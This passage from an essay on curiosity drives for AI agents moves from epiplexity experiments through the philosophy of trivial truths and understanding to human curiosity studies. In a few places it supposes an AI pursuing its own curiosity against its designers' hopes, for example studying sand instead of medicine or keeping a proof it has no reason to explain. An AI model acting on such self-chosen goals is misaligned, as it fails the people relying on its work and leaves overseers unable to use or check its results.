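Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, so the network only had to learn to copy the row with a shift, which it did quickly. It made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, the loss kept falling during training as the network learned more about how the moving patterns behave.

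The three programs that generated these data are almost identical and use the same amount of computation, so a measure based only on program length would not distinguish between them.

But the result for Rule 30 depends on the observer. An ordinary computer can run the rule forward for 48 steps with about 3,000 cell updates. The transformers had to predict the final row without writing down the rows in between, which was too hard for them. Decrypting a cipher without its key would be too hard for the computer as well.

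Another experiment shows that more computing power can reduce the amount of structure measured. Finzi and colleagues trained some transformers to predict 64 steps of Rule 54 directly, and others to write out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they apparently learned more about the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program.

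Chess may have a similar threshold, at an amount of computing power far out of reach. A short program could play perfectly by checking every line of play to the end, but this would take impossibly long. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead used a network with tens of millions of parameters. An agent with unlimited computing power would have no use for what AlphaZero learned about openings and the value of the pieces.

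### Hidden cells and inverted hashes

Rule 30 is probably one-way, meaning that it is easy to run forwards but hard to reverse. Over just eight steps, transformers learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as theoretically possible, but they fell short of the theoretical limit when working out the starting row from the final one. In ordinary information theory, predicting one thing and then another takes the same number of bits in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order can matter for observers with limited computing power, assuming that one-way functions exist that give every input a different output.

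They then made the reverse problem easier in small steps. Each network saw a row of 32 cells with up to five hidden, and predicted the row after four steps of Rule 30. With *h* hidden cells, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows. Even a perfect predictor has a loss of *h* bits, because the output also reveals which starting row was the real one. The networks reached this minimum loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with *h*. This is consistent with the networks running every candidate row forward and discarding those that contradict the output cells seen so far.

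The estimated epiplexity rose with each hidden cell. The program that made the data only runs the rule and hides some cells, so the networks had to learn a method of inference that the program doesn't contain. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery's author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who predicts the name has to infer it from the clues.

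A second task allowed a cleverer method than trial and error. The network received a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow another, with the entries for some symbols missing, and then predicted a sequence of 512 symbols. It could look up the probabilities it had and estimate the others from the sequence so far. It needed both skills only when the table was partly filled, and epiplexity was higher then than when the table was complete or empty.

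Hash inversion can therefore teach an agent something when the problem is small or the hash is weak. A network can learn to sort through the 32 candidates that five hidden cells allow. Forty hidden cells would allow about a trillion, so the network's loss would hardly fall within any realistic amount of training, and a fully scrambled hash would look like noise throughout.

Even in the solvable cases, an agent driven by epiplexity is rewarded for its method rather than for each answer. Once it has a program that tries every candidate, inverting another hash doesn't make the program any longer. An agent rewarded for information gain would earn another 40 bits for every 40-bit puzzle it solved. The agent driven by epiplexity could still earn more reward by finding a shortcut like the one for the crude four-digit hash, because the shortcut is a new method.

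### Chess, text and pictures

Finzi and colleagues also tested whether learning more structure helps with new tasks. They wrote out games from the chess website Lichess with either the moves first and the final board last, or the board first. Working out the board from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while predicting the moves from the board requires inferring how the game might have gone.

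They trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters of these games. The board-first order left more uncertainty but had higher epiplexity. With small computing budgets, the difference vanished, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter networks from each group on 50,000 examples of two other tasks. Both groups were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first group, which had higher epiplexity, was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two tasks within the same game.

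Of the kinds of data compared, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small greyscale pictures. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Finzi and colleagues also give a formula for larger data sets, based on how fast published models improved with more data. Assuming ample computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words) and about 5 billion for a trillion tokens of small pictures. They suggest that text's greater structure helps explain why training on it prepares a model for so many other tasks.

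These estimates come from loss curves, so some of the 90 billion bits may be arbitrary information, like the entries in a phone directory. A network's loss on text falls as the network learns grammar and arithmetic, but also as it memorises which actor appeared in which film.

Adaptive Data Optimization, by Jiang and others, is a related method already used to choose training data. It favours the parts of a data set on which a model's loss is falling fastest. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and 125 billion tokens, it improved performance on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues found that it had also selected data with higher epiplexity, although it was not designed to.

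### Invented games

Epiplexity was designed to compare data sets, and it would be an odd goal for an agent. If 1,000 planets all obey a single 500-bit law and another 1,000 each obey a different 500-bit law, then with enough observations the first group has an epiplexity of 500 bits and the second has 500,000. An agent that maximised epiplexity would study the second group and prefer that nobody found a law to unify it. An agent rewarded for compression progress would earn about 499,500 bits for finding one.

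The agent could also invent its own subjects to study. If each cell's next state in an automaton depends on five cells instead of three, there are about 4.3 billion possible rules. With seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Many of these rules are probably trivial or chaotic, but the agent could train a small network on each and keep the ones where the loss continued to fall. It would have to look for rules with unfamiliar behaviour, since it would learn nothing from patterns it already knows.

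Even a single rule might be enough. In Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid, simple rules produce stable blocks, patterns that travel, and "guns" that emit more travelling patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect the number of patterns worth knowing to grow with the size of the board, though they haven't proved it.

They stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to any particular task. An agent with this drive could therefore spend its whole existence on systems that nobody else has any reason to care about. It's unclear whether the agent would be acquiring understanding or only elaborate trivia.

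It would pass our three tests for understanding these systems. Someone who knows how moving patterns collide can explain many boards with a few principles, apply those principles to boards they have never seen, and work out what would happen if one cell were different.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that such knowledge is always worth having. *Higher Order Truths about Chmess* (Dennett, 2007) introduces chmess, an invented game that is the same as chess except that the king can move two squares in any direction. Chmess has as many truths as chess, and they are just as hard to discover. People could show great ingenuity in proving theorems about it and correcting each other's proofs, but Dennett thinks this would be a waste of their time. He warns philosophy students against spending their careers on similar work.

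Chmess and chess have similar structure, so their epiplexity would barely differ. Dennett distinguishes them partly because people have played chess for centuries and he considers it a deep and important human creation. One of his tests for a research topic is whether anyone outside the field can be persuaded to care about the answer. He treats failing this test as only a warning sign, because some difficult subjects are worth pursuing even if outsiders are unimpressed.

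Pure mathematics works out the consequences of chosen rules, often with no application in view, so a rule against studying invented systems would wrongly exclude it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025), an online explainer, considers all the theorems that the proof checker Lean would accept. A short program could in principle list them by checking every possible text, so the collection has little structure for an unlimited observer. A limited observer would do better to learn many reusable ideas, roughly as mathematicians do.

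But mathematicians are selective about which rule systems they study. They tend to value ideas that connect many parts of mathematics, and some of these ideas turn out to describe the world. Einstein, for example, used curved geometry in general relativity. A theorem about chmess usually leads only to more theorems about chmess. An agent that maximises epiplexity has no reason to prefer the connected ideas, and may even have a reason to avoid them, because a connection shortens the total description.

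An agent can also learn skills from invented systems that help with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on rules like Rule 54 did better on other tasks than networks trained on simple or chaotic rules. A person may also learn patience and planning from chess. These benefits probably shrink with repetition, because after a thousand games the agent already has the general skills, and most of what it can learn from the next game is specific to that game.

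Mastering chmess therefore seems to be real understanding of something unimportant. This makes it a harder case than the random digits, which offer nothing to understand. It is also more tempting for a capable agent, because data about invented worlds is quick to produce. A computer can produce millions of rows of a new automaton in a second, while a biologist may wait weeks for the result of one experiment on living cells.

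## Trivial truths and what makes understanding valuable

An agent that masters one invented game after another may gain real understanding and still be wasting its time. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, discuss a simpler version of this problem. Many of them hold that inquiry aims at truth. Alvin Goldman goes further and holds that true belief is the only thing valuable in itself from an intellectual point of view, and that good evidence and careful reasoning matter because they tend to lead to it. On this view, it is hard to say what is wrong with spending one's life memorising phone books.

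Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening reading the phone book of Topeka, Kansas, has missed a chance to enrich their mind. He also adapts Ernest Sosa's example of a desk with 53 motes of dust on it, which anyone sitting there could count. Even without looking at anything, a person with a thousand true beliefs could derive 499,500 more by joining pairs of them with "and", but hardly anyone would think it worth doing.

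Grimm accepts that curiosity makes us want some truths for their own sake. Goldman's example is the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, which fascinates people who will never have any use for it. But it doesn't follow that we want every truth for its own sake. Someone may read *Don Quixote* for its own sake because it is funny and poignant, and see no value in reading the fine print of a Sears catalogue. This leaves the question of what makes some truths worth wanting.

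### A little value for every truth

Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch don't think a truth needs any special feature to be worth believing. As Grimm reconstructs their principle, it is good, other things being equal, to believe any proposition if and only if it is true. On this view, we don't count specks of dust because life is short and other things matter more. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also argues that truth can be a fundamental value without requiring us to value all truths equally.

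Grimm replies that if counting dust became worthwhile once we had enough time, immortality would be as dreary as the philosopher Bernard Williams thought. This reply depends on people finding the task tedious, and an AI might not.

A stronger objection is that enough trivial truths could add up to more value than important ones. If a random bit is worth a millionth as much as a law of nature, then reading our disk of a billion random bits is worth as much as discovering a thousand laws. People can say that life is too short to read it, but that excuse gets weaker as an agent gets faster. Defenders of the principle could say that the value of trivial truths levels off, so that a billion phone numbers are worth hardly more than a hundred. They would then have to explain why the value of physics doesn't level off just as quickly, and they couldn't do so by pointing out that physics is true,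 because the phone numbers are true too.

### Sand and stars

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, thinks the problem of trivial truths rests on a mistake about counting. Suppose one door hides the distance between two grains of sand, and another hides the truth that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Anyone who wants to learn will open the second door. According to the standard argument, each door hides one truth, so inquiry must aim at something besides truth.

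Treanor changes the doors so that one hides the truth that Affan has a daughter, and the other hides the truth that Affan has a daughter and a son. We would again open the second door, but only because there is more truth behind it. Treanor argues that the same may hold for the stars, since the number of sentences doesn't measure the amount of truth. For example, the four-word German sentence "Hannover erzielt den Anschlusstreffer" means that Hannover scored and is now one goal behind, which takes a much longer sentence in English. Treanor claims only that nobody has shown the two amounts of truth to be equal, and doesn't claim to have shown that the star sentence contains more.

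One way to compare equal amounts of truth is to count bits. On a beach a kilometre long, recording the distance between two grains of sand to the nearest millimetre takes about 20 bits, so 25 such distances take as many bits as our earlier 500-bit law. Almost everyone would choose the law over the 25 distances, or even over 25,000. If bits measure the amount of truth, the standard argument works after all.

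Treanor could count a truth's consequences instead of bits. A law of gravitation has consequences for every planet, whereas the distance between two grains seems to have hardly any. But strictly speaking, every truth has infinitely many consequences. If the grains are 4 millimetres apart, it follows that they are 4 millimetres apart or the moon is made of cheese. We would have to decide which consequences count, and the natural way is to pick the ones worth knowing, which brings back the question of what makes a truth significant.

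### Interest and puzzlement

The epistemologist William Alston restricted the aim of true belief to matters "of interest or importance to us". Philip Kitcher similarly says that science tries to answer the questions that matter to us, including some that fascinate us for no practical reason. Their view fits ordinary cases well. For example, the typeface of a phone book matters to whoever has to print it but not to most other people.

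Almost anything could interest somebody, which is a problem for the view that interest makes a truth worth knowing. On that view, it would be worthwhile for a collector who loves phone numbers to spend an evening reading the Topeka directory, and just as worthwhile for an AI to spend its time inverting hashes if training had left it fascinated by them.

Grimm finds Kitcher's account too vague and looks for the kinds of question that attract curiosity. One is "What is she doing?" For example, most of us would be mildly interested in what a stranger at the next café table is reading. Another is "Why are things this way rather than that?", which we might ask on seeing that the moon is sometimes a sliver and sometimes full. Grimm thinks only the question about the moon expresses purely intellectual curiosity. Philosophers follow the news of which professors are changing universities because it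 might affect them. If the same news came from Alpha Centauri, they would lose interest once the novelty wore off. The moon can puzzle us even when we have nothing at stake.

Puzzlement also differs from a wish to predict. Grimm quotes Jonathan Lear, who imagines beings that watch the sun set and the moon rise, learn to expect both, and never wonder why they happen.

But puzzlement doesn't exclude trivia because, as Alston observed, we can ask for an explanation of anything. We can ask why one grain of sand is 4 millimetres from another rather than 5, and the answer is probably a long story about waves, wind and feet. The question has the same form as asking why the tide is high now and was low this morning. One difference is that the explanation of the tides applies to coasts all over the world, while the story about the grains applies only to those two grains.

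### Understanding instead of truths

Perhaps, then, understanding is the real good, and the number of truths doesn't matter. Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin both defend the importance of understanding and emphasise how the parts of an explanation fit together. The idea is old. Grimm (2011) reports in *The Value of Understanding* that several scholars think the Greek word *episteme*, from which epistemology takes its name, means something closer to understanding than to knowledge. The Greeks wanted to see how the parts of the world were systematically related.

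This explains why learning more phone book entries adds almost nothing to anyone's understanding, since little connects the entries except alphabetical order. Elgin goes further and argues that even falsehoods can help us understand. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature but ignores the forces between molecules, so it is not exactly true of any real gas. It still explains more than a long table of accurate measurements, which would contain more truths. Other philosophers, such as Kareem Khalifa, reply that the false parts contribute nothing to the understanding, but on either view counting truths is a poor way to measure understanding.

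Understanding doesn't solve the whole problem, however, because people can understand invented games too. We also need to know which subjects are worth understanding.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, mathematicians faced the opposite case, an important question whose answer few people could understand. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that the paper ran to 166 pages but contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

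The medallists object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying these ideas, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warn that rapidly producing true-or-false verdicts could crowd out this process. In *Understanding the Progress of Science*, McCoy similarly describes understanding as the main aim of science and problem-solving as a way to measure it.

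*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) explains why an answer without understanding is worth little. People who lack understanding often can't tell which question they need answered, so mathematicians can't just supply correct answers on request. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Other mathematicians haven't been able to follow the proof fully, and even if it is valid, it has had much less impact than one would hope.

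Not every Fields medallist agreed. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11 by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences of 7, 19 and 37, which have differences of 12 and 18, and those differ by 6. He never found a proof, but he later understood sequences of this kind better because he had discovered them for himself. The story supports the medallists' view that people learn from working on problems. But Gowers thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum. Some want understanding above all and solve problems as a means to it, while others have the reverse priorities. He doesn't think either temperament is wrong.

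In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says standards of understanding change and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. He also thinks discovering truths may have value even if nobody understands them. In the other response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers, and asks why we should assume that an AI can be very good at proving theorems without understanding them.

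Doğan's question matters for a curious AI because the declaration is about understanding among people. An AI might understand its 166-page proof well enough to adapt it to other equations while no human reader could. This would satisfy a drive that rewarded understanding, and the drive would give the AI no reason to explain the proof to anyone.

### Understanding as compression

A designer who wants an AI to seek understanding needs to know what understanding consists of. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* proposes a definition close to Schmidhuber's formula. A logic student who has just crammed for an exam may be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that Wilkenfeld hasn't memorised, but Wilkenfeld can reconstruct it from a few basic facts and rules. One of his fellow students had memorised an entire proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

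Our first test of understanding, explaining much with little, comes from Wilkenfeld's view. His full definition requires the stored description to be accurate and adds two conditions that a measure of compression lacks. The information must be the kind that is useful in the context, so being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook doesn't count as understanding logic. The person must also be able to unpack the description. Someone who copies Einstein's equations from a blackboard has a very short formula for gravity but can't use it to make predictions. Knowing which button starts a program that makes the predictions doesn't count for much either.

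Requiring people to be able to unpack the description helps exclude those who hold a formula without insight, but it less clearly helps with machines. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a zip file need not provide more understanding than the original, even though a computer can unpack it perfectly. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition is about persons. A computer might store a proof by recording which symbols tend to repeat, but it would be surprising if any person could remember it that way. He thinks the kinds of compression people actually use generally do amount to understanding.

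He gives a similar answer about the Sheffer stroke, a logical symbol meaning "not both". It can replace "and", "or" and "not", so it allows a very compact system of logic. But "*p* and *q*" becomes "not both (not both *p* and *q*) and (not both *p* and *q*)", which few people can work with. Wilkenfeld says that for most of us, using the system would be a matter of memorisation.

This reply may not work for an AI. Lawrence and colleagues extend Wilkenfeld's account to AI systems, but an AI may have no trouble with the Sheffer stroke or with tables of repeated symbols. If the human limits don't apply, we need another reason to deny that the zip file counts as understanding. Our tests of new cases and what-if questions provide one, but they require more than compression.

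Good explanations can also be longer than the facts they explain. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands that he came home late because a meeting ran long. Recording that he was late takes one bit, so adding the reason makes the record longer. Wilkenfeld answers that his spouse understands the event better than the daughter does, because she has sat through such meetings and can infer how he felt and what probably held things up. The explanation is worth the extra length because it lets her make these inferences.

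This is a reasonable answer for a definition of understanding, but it doesn't apply to compression progress. Wilkenfeld counts the useful information a person could generate, including answers to questions that have never come up, but Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded only for shortening the record it already has. If that record contains only one late evening, the agent is better off without the explanation.

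Wilkenfeld concedes a related point about fitting curves to 22 noisy measurements that really follow a quadratic. Storing the measurements exactly using the quadratic takes 25 numbers, three for the curve and 22 for the errors. A curve of degree ten takes only 11 numbers, so if it happened to pass through all the points, it would describe them more briefly. Wilkenfeld accepts that it would then provide better understanding of those 22 points alone. The quadratic gives better understanding of how they fit into the wider world, because it predicts new points more accurately.

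*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) concludes that understanding leads to compression but isn't the same thing. It treats a mental model of how things are related as what matters, and compression as that model's "representational shadow". It also suggests that people compress as much as they do partly because understanding is social. Short explanations are easier to pass on, so an AI that worked alone and had plenty of memory might have less use for them. Compression would still help it avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, which is Wilkenfeld's main reason for valuing compression.

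If compression is only a sign of understanding, rewarding it carries the same risk that the medallists see in rewarding solved problems. The sign is reliable in most of science, where data are varied and regularities take work to find, but it fails for a billion encrypted zeros.

### Significance without anyone's interests

Wilkenfeld's definition also relies heavily on the word "useful", because the information has to be useful and context determines what is. He accepts that what counts as understanding therefore varies with context. Someone who wants to understand why two people became friends may need a psychological theory to give a talk, but quite different information to get through a party. An AI that learns for its own sake has no such purpose to determine which information is useful. This leaves open whether we could define significance for such an agent without referring to anybody's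 interests.

The most promising idea is to define a truth's significance by how much else it helps to explain. This works fairly well within a subject. A person, an alien or a machine that wants to understand the planets has reason to value the law of gravitation above the position of Mars last Tuesday, because the law helps to explain that position and many others.

Comparing subjects is harder, because we have to decide how much each thing explained should count. Most ordinary matter is hydrogen and helium, so if we counted by mass, a fact about how gas cools between galaxies would be far more significant than the genetic code, which as far as we know applies only on Earth. If we counted by the number of bits needed to describe things, the shapes of sand grains would count for more than human history. We could give extra weight to living things or to minds, but then we would be using our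 own interests to choose the weights.

Someone could insist that one of these measures is correct whatever people feel about it. If the correct one counts by mass, biology is a minor subject. This position is consistent, but it gives us no reason to think that an AI's curiosity would be the mistaken one.

Nearly every capable agent will need some mathematics and physics to achieve other goals, but that overlap with our interests doesn't show that these subjects are worth knowing for their own sake.

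If significance does depend on interests, an AI could be curious in the same way we are, but about entirely different things. It might, for example, be fascinated by how grains of sand pack together. It notices that some piles are denser than others, wonders why, and finds a short theory that explains thousands of piles and predicts new ones. It knows that people would rather it studied cancer, but it doesn't share their interests, much as Gowers doesn't fully share the priorities of the mathematicians who signed the letter. The AI need not have made a mistake, though its designers may have made one if they expected a love of understanding to lead to medicine.

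## Human curiosity: trivia, clickbait and noise

Like an agent fascinated by sand, people spend time on questions whose answers they will never use. Psychologists have measured how much people give up for such answers and what makes one question more attractive than another. Their results let us compare human curiosity with the formal drives.

### The information gap

The economist George Loewenstein proposed the best-known psychological theory of curiosity in *The psychology of curiosity* (1994). He describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone notices an information gap between what they know and what they want to know. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but brief, why people act on it impulsively, and why the answer so often disappoints them.

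According to the theory, a little knowledge makes people more curious. Someone who has followed a murder trial for a week may be desperate to know the verdict, which they wouldn't have wondered about before they heard of the trial. *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, including Loewenstein, 2009) explains that the first piece of information sharply raises how much a person wants to know, which widens the gap between that and what they already know. As the person gets close to knowing everything they want, the gap shrinks and curiosity falls. The paper compares the first piece of information to the smell of food, which can make people hungrier.

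The gap also depends on attention. In one of Loewenstein's examples, a person who knows 47 of the 50 American state capitals tends to think about the three they don't know, while someone who knows only three tends to think about those three. Disagreement can also draw attention to a gap. In notes on Loewenstein's review, Boris Smus mentions an experiment that put students into groups designed to produce either conflict or consensus. In the conflict groups, 45% gave up their recess to watch a film, compared with 18% in the consensus groups.

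The theory doesn't require the answer to be important. Someone may be bothered by not knowing the three missing capitals even if they will never visit any of them.

### Paying for trivia

Kang and colleagues tested the theory with 40 trivia questions. Nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology read the questions in a brain scanner. They guessed each answer silently, rated their curiosity and their confidence in the guess, and then saw the correct answer.

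The students were most curious when they were about 50% confident. With P for confidence, the curve that best fitted their ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

where 0 is a student's average curiosity and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The last term is largest when P is ½, and it disappears when the student is certain of being right or certain of being wrong.

This differs from information gain. Suppose that as far as one student can tell, a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, while another student has narrowed it down to two. Learning the answer gives the first student about 10 bits and the second only 1 bit. An agent rewarded for information gain would find the question ten times as attractive in the first student's position, but the curve predicts that the second student will be more curious:

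| What the student knows | Information gain from the answer | Predicted curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (1,000 possible answers) | 10 bits | 0.5 below average |
| The answer is one of two | 1 bit | 0.5 above average |
| The answer | 0 | 0.9 below average |

Uncertainty had a correlation of 0.44 with curiosity, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The subject of the question probably explains much of the rest.

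Questions that made the students more curious also produced more activity in the left caudate, a deep brain structure that is active when people anticipate many kinds of reward. Since this activity might only mean that the students were more attentive, Kang and colleagues also tested whether students would give something up for the answers. They gave each of ten students 25 tokens and 50 questions, and each answer took one token. The tokens had no cash value, but spending one meant going without another answer. Another 20 students had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer and could skip ahead at any time. Students were more likely to spend a token or wait for an answer when they were more curious, and the pattern was clear in 28 of the 30 individually. Those in the waiting group waited about 3.7 seconds longer for every standard deviation of extra curiosity.

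The students gave up only a little, but they did so for answers they had no obvious use for. Twelve students from another group came back 11 to 16 days later for a memory test. When their original guess had been wrong, they were more likely to remember the right answer if they had been curious about it.

### Risking electric shocks

People will also risk pain to satisfy their curiosity. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people short videos of magic tricks. After each video, a wheel of fortune showed the odds of a gamble, with the chance of losing ranging from about 17% to 83%. Participants who gambled and won might see the secret of the trick after the experiment, but those who lost could expect an electric shock. They had already felt a sample shock, and they wore the electrodes throughout. In other rounds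 the prize was food, and the researchers had asked everyone to arrive hungry.

The more curious people were about a trick, the more often they gambled. A one-unit rise in the curiosity rating, as the researchers scaled it, about doubled the odds of gambling, enough to raise a 50% chance to 68%. The desire for food had a similar effect. People gambled less often when a shock was more likely, so they were weighing their curiosity against the risk.

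To test whether curiosity made people too optimistic about winning, Lau and colleagues asked 29 new participants to estimate their chances before each decision. The estimates hardly depended on how curious or hungry the participants were, and a statistical comparison favoured a model without these ratings by a factor of about 180. People therefore seem to have taken the risk knowingly.

Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The striatum, the region that includes the caudate, was more active when they accepted a gamble than when they refused, whether the prize was an answer or food. Lau and colleagues suggest that curiosity produces a strong urge, like a hungry person's on seeing a menu, which can be stronger than the value of the prize justifies. They caution that activity in this region may have other causes.

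The secret of a magic trick explains something, and it might help someone see through other tricks. There is less to understand in whether a pen will give an electric shock, which Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan used to test curiosity in *The Pandora Effect* (2016). The Association for Psychological Science summarises the study in *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. Hsee and Ruan left 54 students in a room with ten pens, supposedly from an earlier experiment, and said they could click them to pass the time. Some of the pens gave a shock. Students who could tell which ones from coloured stickers clicked about three pens on average, one harmless and two that shocked them. Students who couldn't tell clicked about five.

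Clicking an unmarked pen reveals whether it gives a shock, which is at most one bit of information. It reveals little or nothing about the next pen, so the pens are like a short row of random digits. An agent rewarded for information gain would have clicked all ten.

In another of Hsee and Ruan's experiments, participants saw 48 buttons that played the sound of either running water or nails scraping a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 buttons when most were unlabelled and about 28 when most were labelled. People who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asks whether scientists might sometimes develop new weapons partly out of curiosity, without paying enough attention to the risks. We can't tell from the experiments, because the students had little else to do and the worst outcome was a brief shock.

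### Following progress

In these experiments, people seem to want any missing piece of information they can easily get. In longer tasks, they also respond to how much they are learning.

Infants show some selectivity in their first year. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed infants aged 7 and 8 months an animated box that repeatedly revealed either a toy or an empty space. They used a statistical model to calculate how many bits of information each event carried, given what the infant had already seen. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 42%.

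The effect was small in this experiment but stronger in a second one with three boxes. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting attention on things they already know or can't yet learn. But the experiment doesn't show that they avoid noise. In most of the sequences the toy appeared at random, so the infants could learn only the odds. An endless series of fair coin tosses would also stay close to the level of surprise the infants preferred.

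*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik et al., 2021) tested more directly whether people can tell learnable tasks from noise. The researchers recruited adults online to play a game about four families of monsters, and analysed data from 382 players. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. The monsters' tastes followed rules of increasing difficulty in three families and were random in the fourth. After some practice with each family, players chose freely among them for 250 turns.

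The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the others no goal.

| Family | Share of turns, told to learn | Share of turns, no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature decides, another distracts | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features decide together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

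The players who were trying to learn spent the most time on the random family, which had no rule to learn. This was a reasonable mistake, because the test would cover all four families and nobody had told them that one was random. They probably thought they had missed a rule, whereas an agent staring at static may know that it is static. The players without a goal are a better test of curiosity. They chose the random family about as often as if they had been picking at random, so they were neither drawn to noise nor put off by it.

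Ten and colleagues then looked for a formula that would predict each player's choices. The best one scored each family by

attraction = *a* × recent success + *b* × learning progress

Recent success was the share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family, and learning progress was the change in that share from the earlier to the later part of those turns. If a player went from 50% right to 90%, progress was 40 percentage points. With the random family, success stayed near 50%, so progress averaged about zero. The numbers *a* and *b* differed from player to player. Including both terms gave the best prediction for more than 70% of players.

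Some players mainly chose families on which they were doing badly. This kept them away from easy tasks but led many of them to the random one. Others mainly chose according to how much progress they were making, much as an agent using Learning Progress Monitoring would. In this second group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the first.

But following progress is far from universal. *b* averaged only slightly above zero and varied widely between players, so many must have tended to leave a family when they were improving at it. They may have felt they had solved it, or they may have wanted a change.

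Other experiments support the idea that learning progress matters. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable patterns. People were more likely to stay where they were learning faster. When they moved on, they favoured environments that looked new and where they expected to make progress. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), by the same group, found that both factors also influenced 102 four-year-olds guessing where characters in a touchscreen game would hide.

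### A human noisy TV

The results on novelty suggest that people might be vulnerable to something like the noisy television. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi and colleagues had people search for rewards in an environment where one region was highly random and contained no rewards, and people kept going back to that region.

The researchers compared three explanations. Suppose the random region has 50 rooms, and every door leads to one of them at random. Someone who seeks surprise gets about 5.6 bits of it from each door, however long they have been there. Someone who seeks information gain loses interest after learning that all the rooms are equally likely. Someone who seeks novelty wants to reach the rooms they have visited least. Their visits are spread over 50 rooms, so each room remains relatively unfamiliar for a long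 time, and they stay longer than the room odds justify. People's choices fitted the novelty explanation best.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration* is therefore evidence against information gain as a model of how people explore. It is weaker evidence that curiosity traps people in noise, because the participants were looking for rewards and thought the random region might contain a better one. They explored that region less when they were less optimistic about finding a better reward. But some of the attraction remained even when there was no prospect of one, and this is the closest human equivalent to the noisy television.

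An earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), also found that novelty explained how people searched for a reward better than surprise or uncertainty did. A novelty seeker heads for rarely visited places even when they know exactly how to get there. The paper suggests that people might seek out uncertainty instead if they were asked to draw an accurate map. If so, the drive behind human exploration depends on what people are trying to do.

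### How clickbait works

A writer can create an information gap on purpose. The headline "Woman finds live crab in her suitcase" contains most of the story. "She opened her suitcase after the flight. You won't believe what was inside" describes the setting but leaves out the crab, so readers have to click to learn what she found. Kang and colleagues observe that news, advertising and entertainment are all partly attempts to create curiosity.

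The promise of a quick answer can make people more curious. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes evidence that curiosity rises when people think further exploration will teach them something, or feel that they are about to learn it. The paper also finds that expecting an answer to take more effort doesn't make people less curious about it. Effort can still affect whether they look for it. According to *Homo Curious* (Shin and Kim, 2019), people decide whether to seek information by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. A reader might therefore be just as curious about the causes of the First World War as about the suitcase, but choose the suitcase because the answer is one click away.

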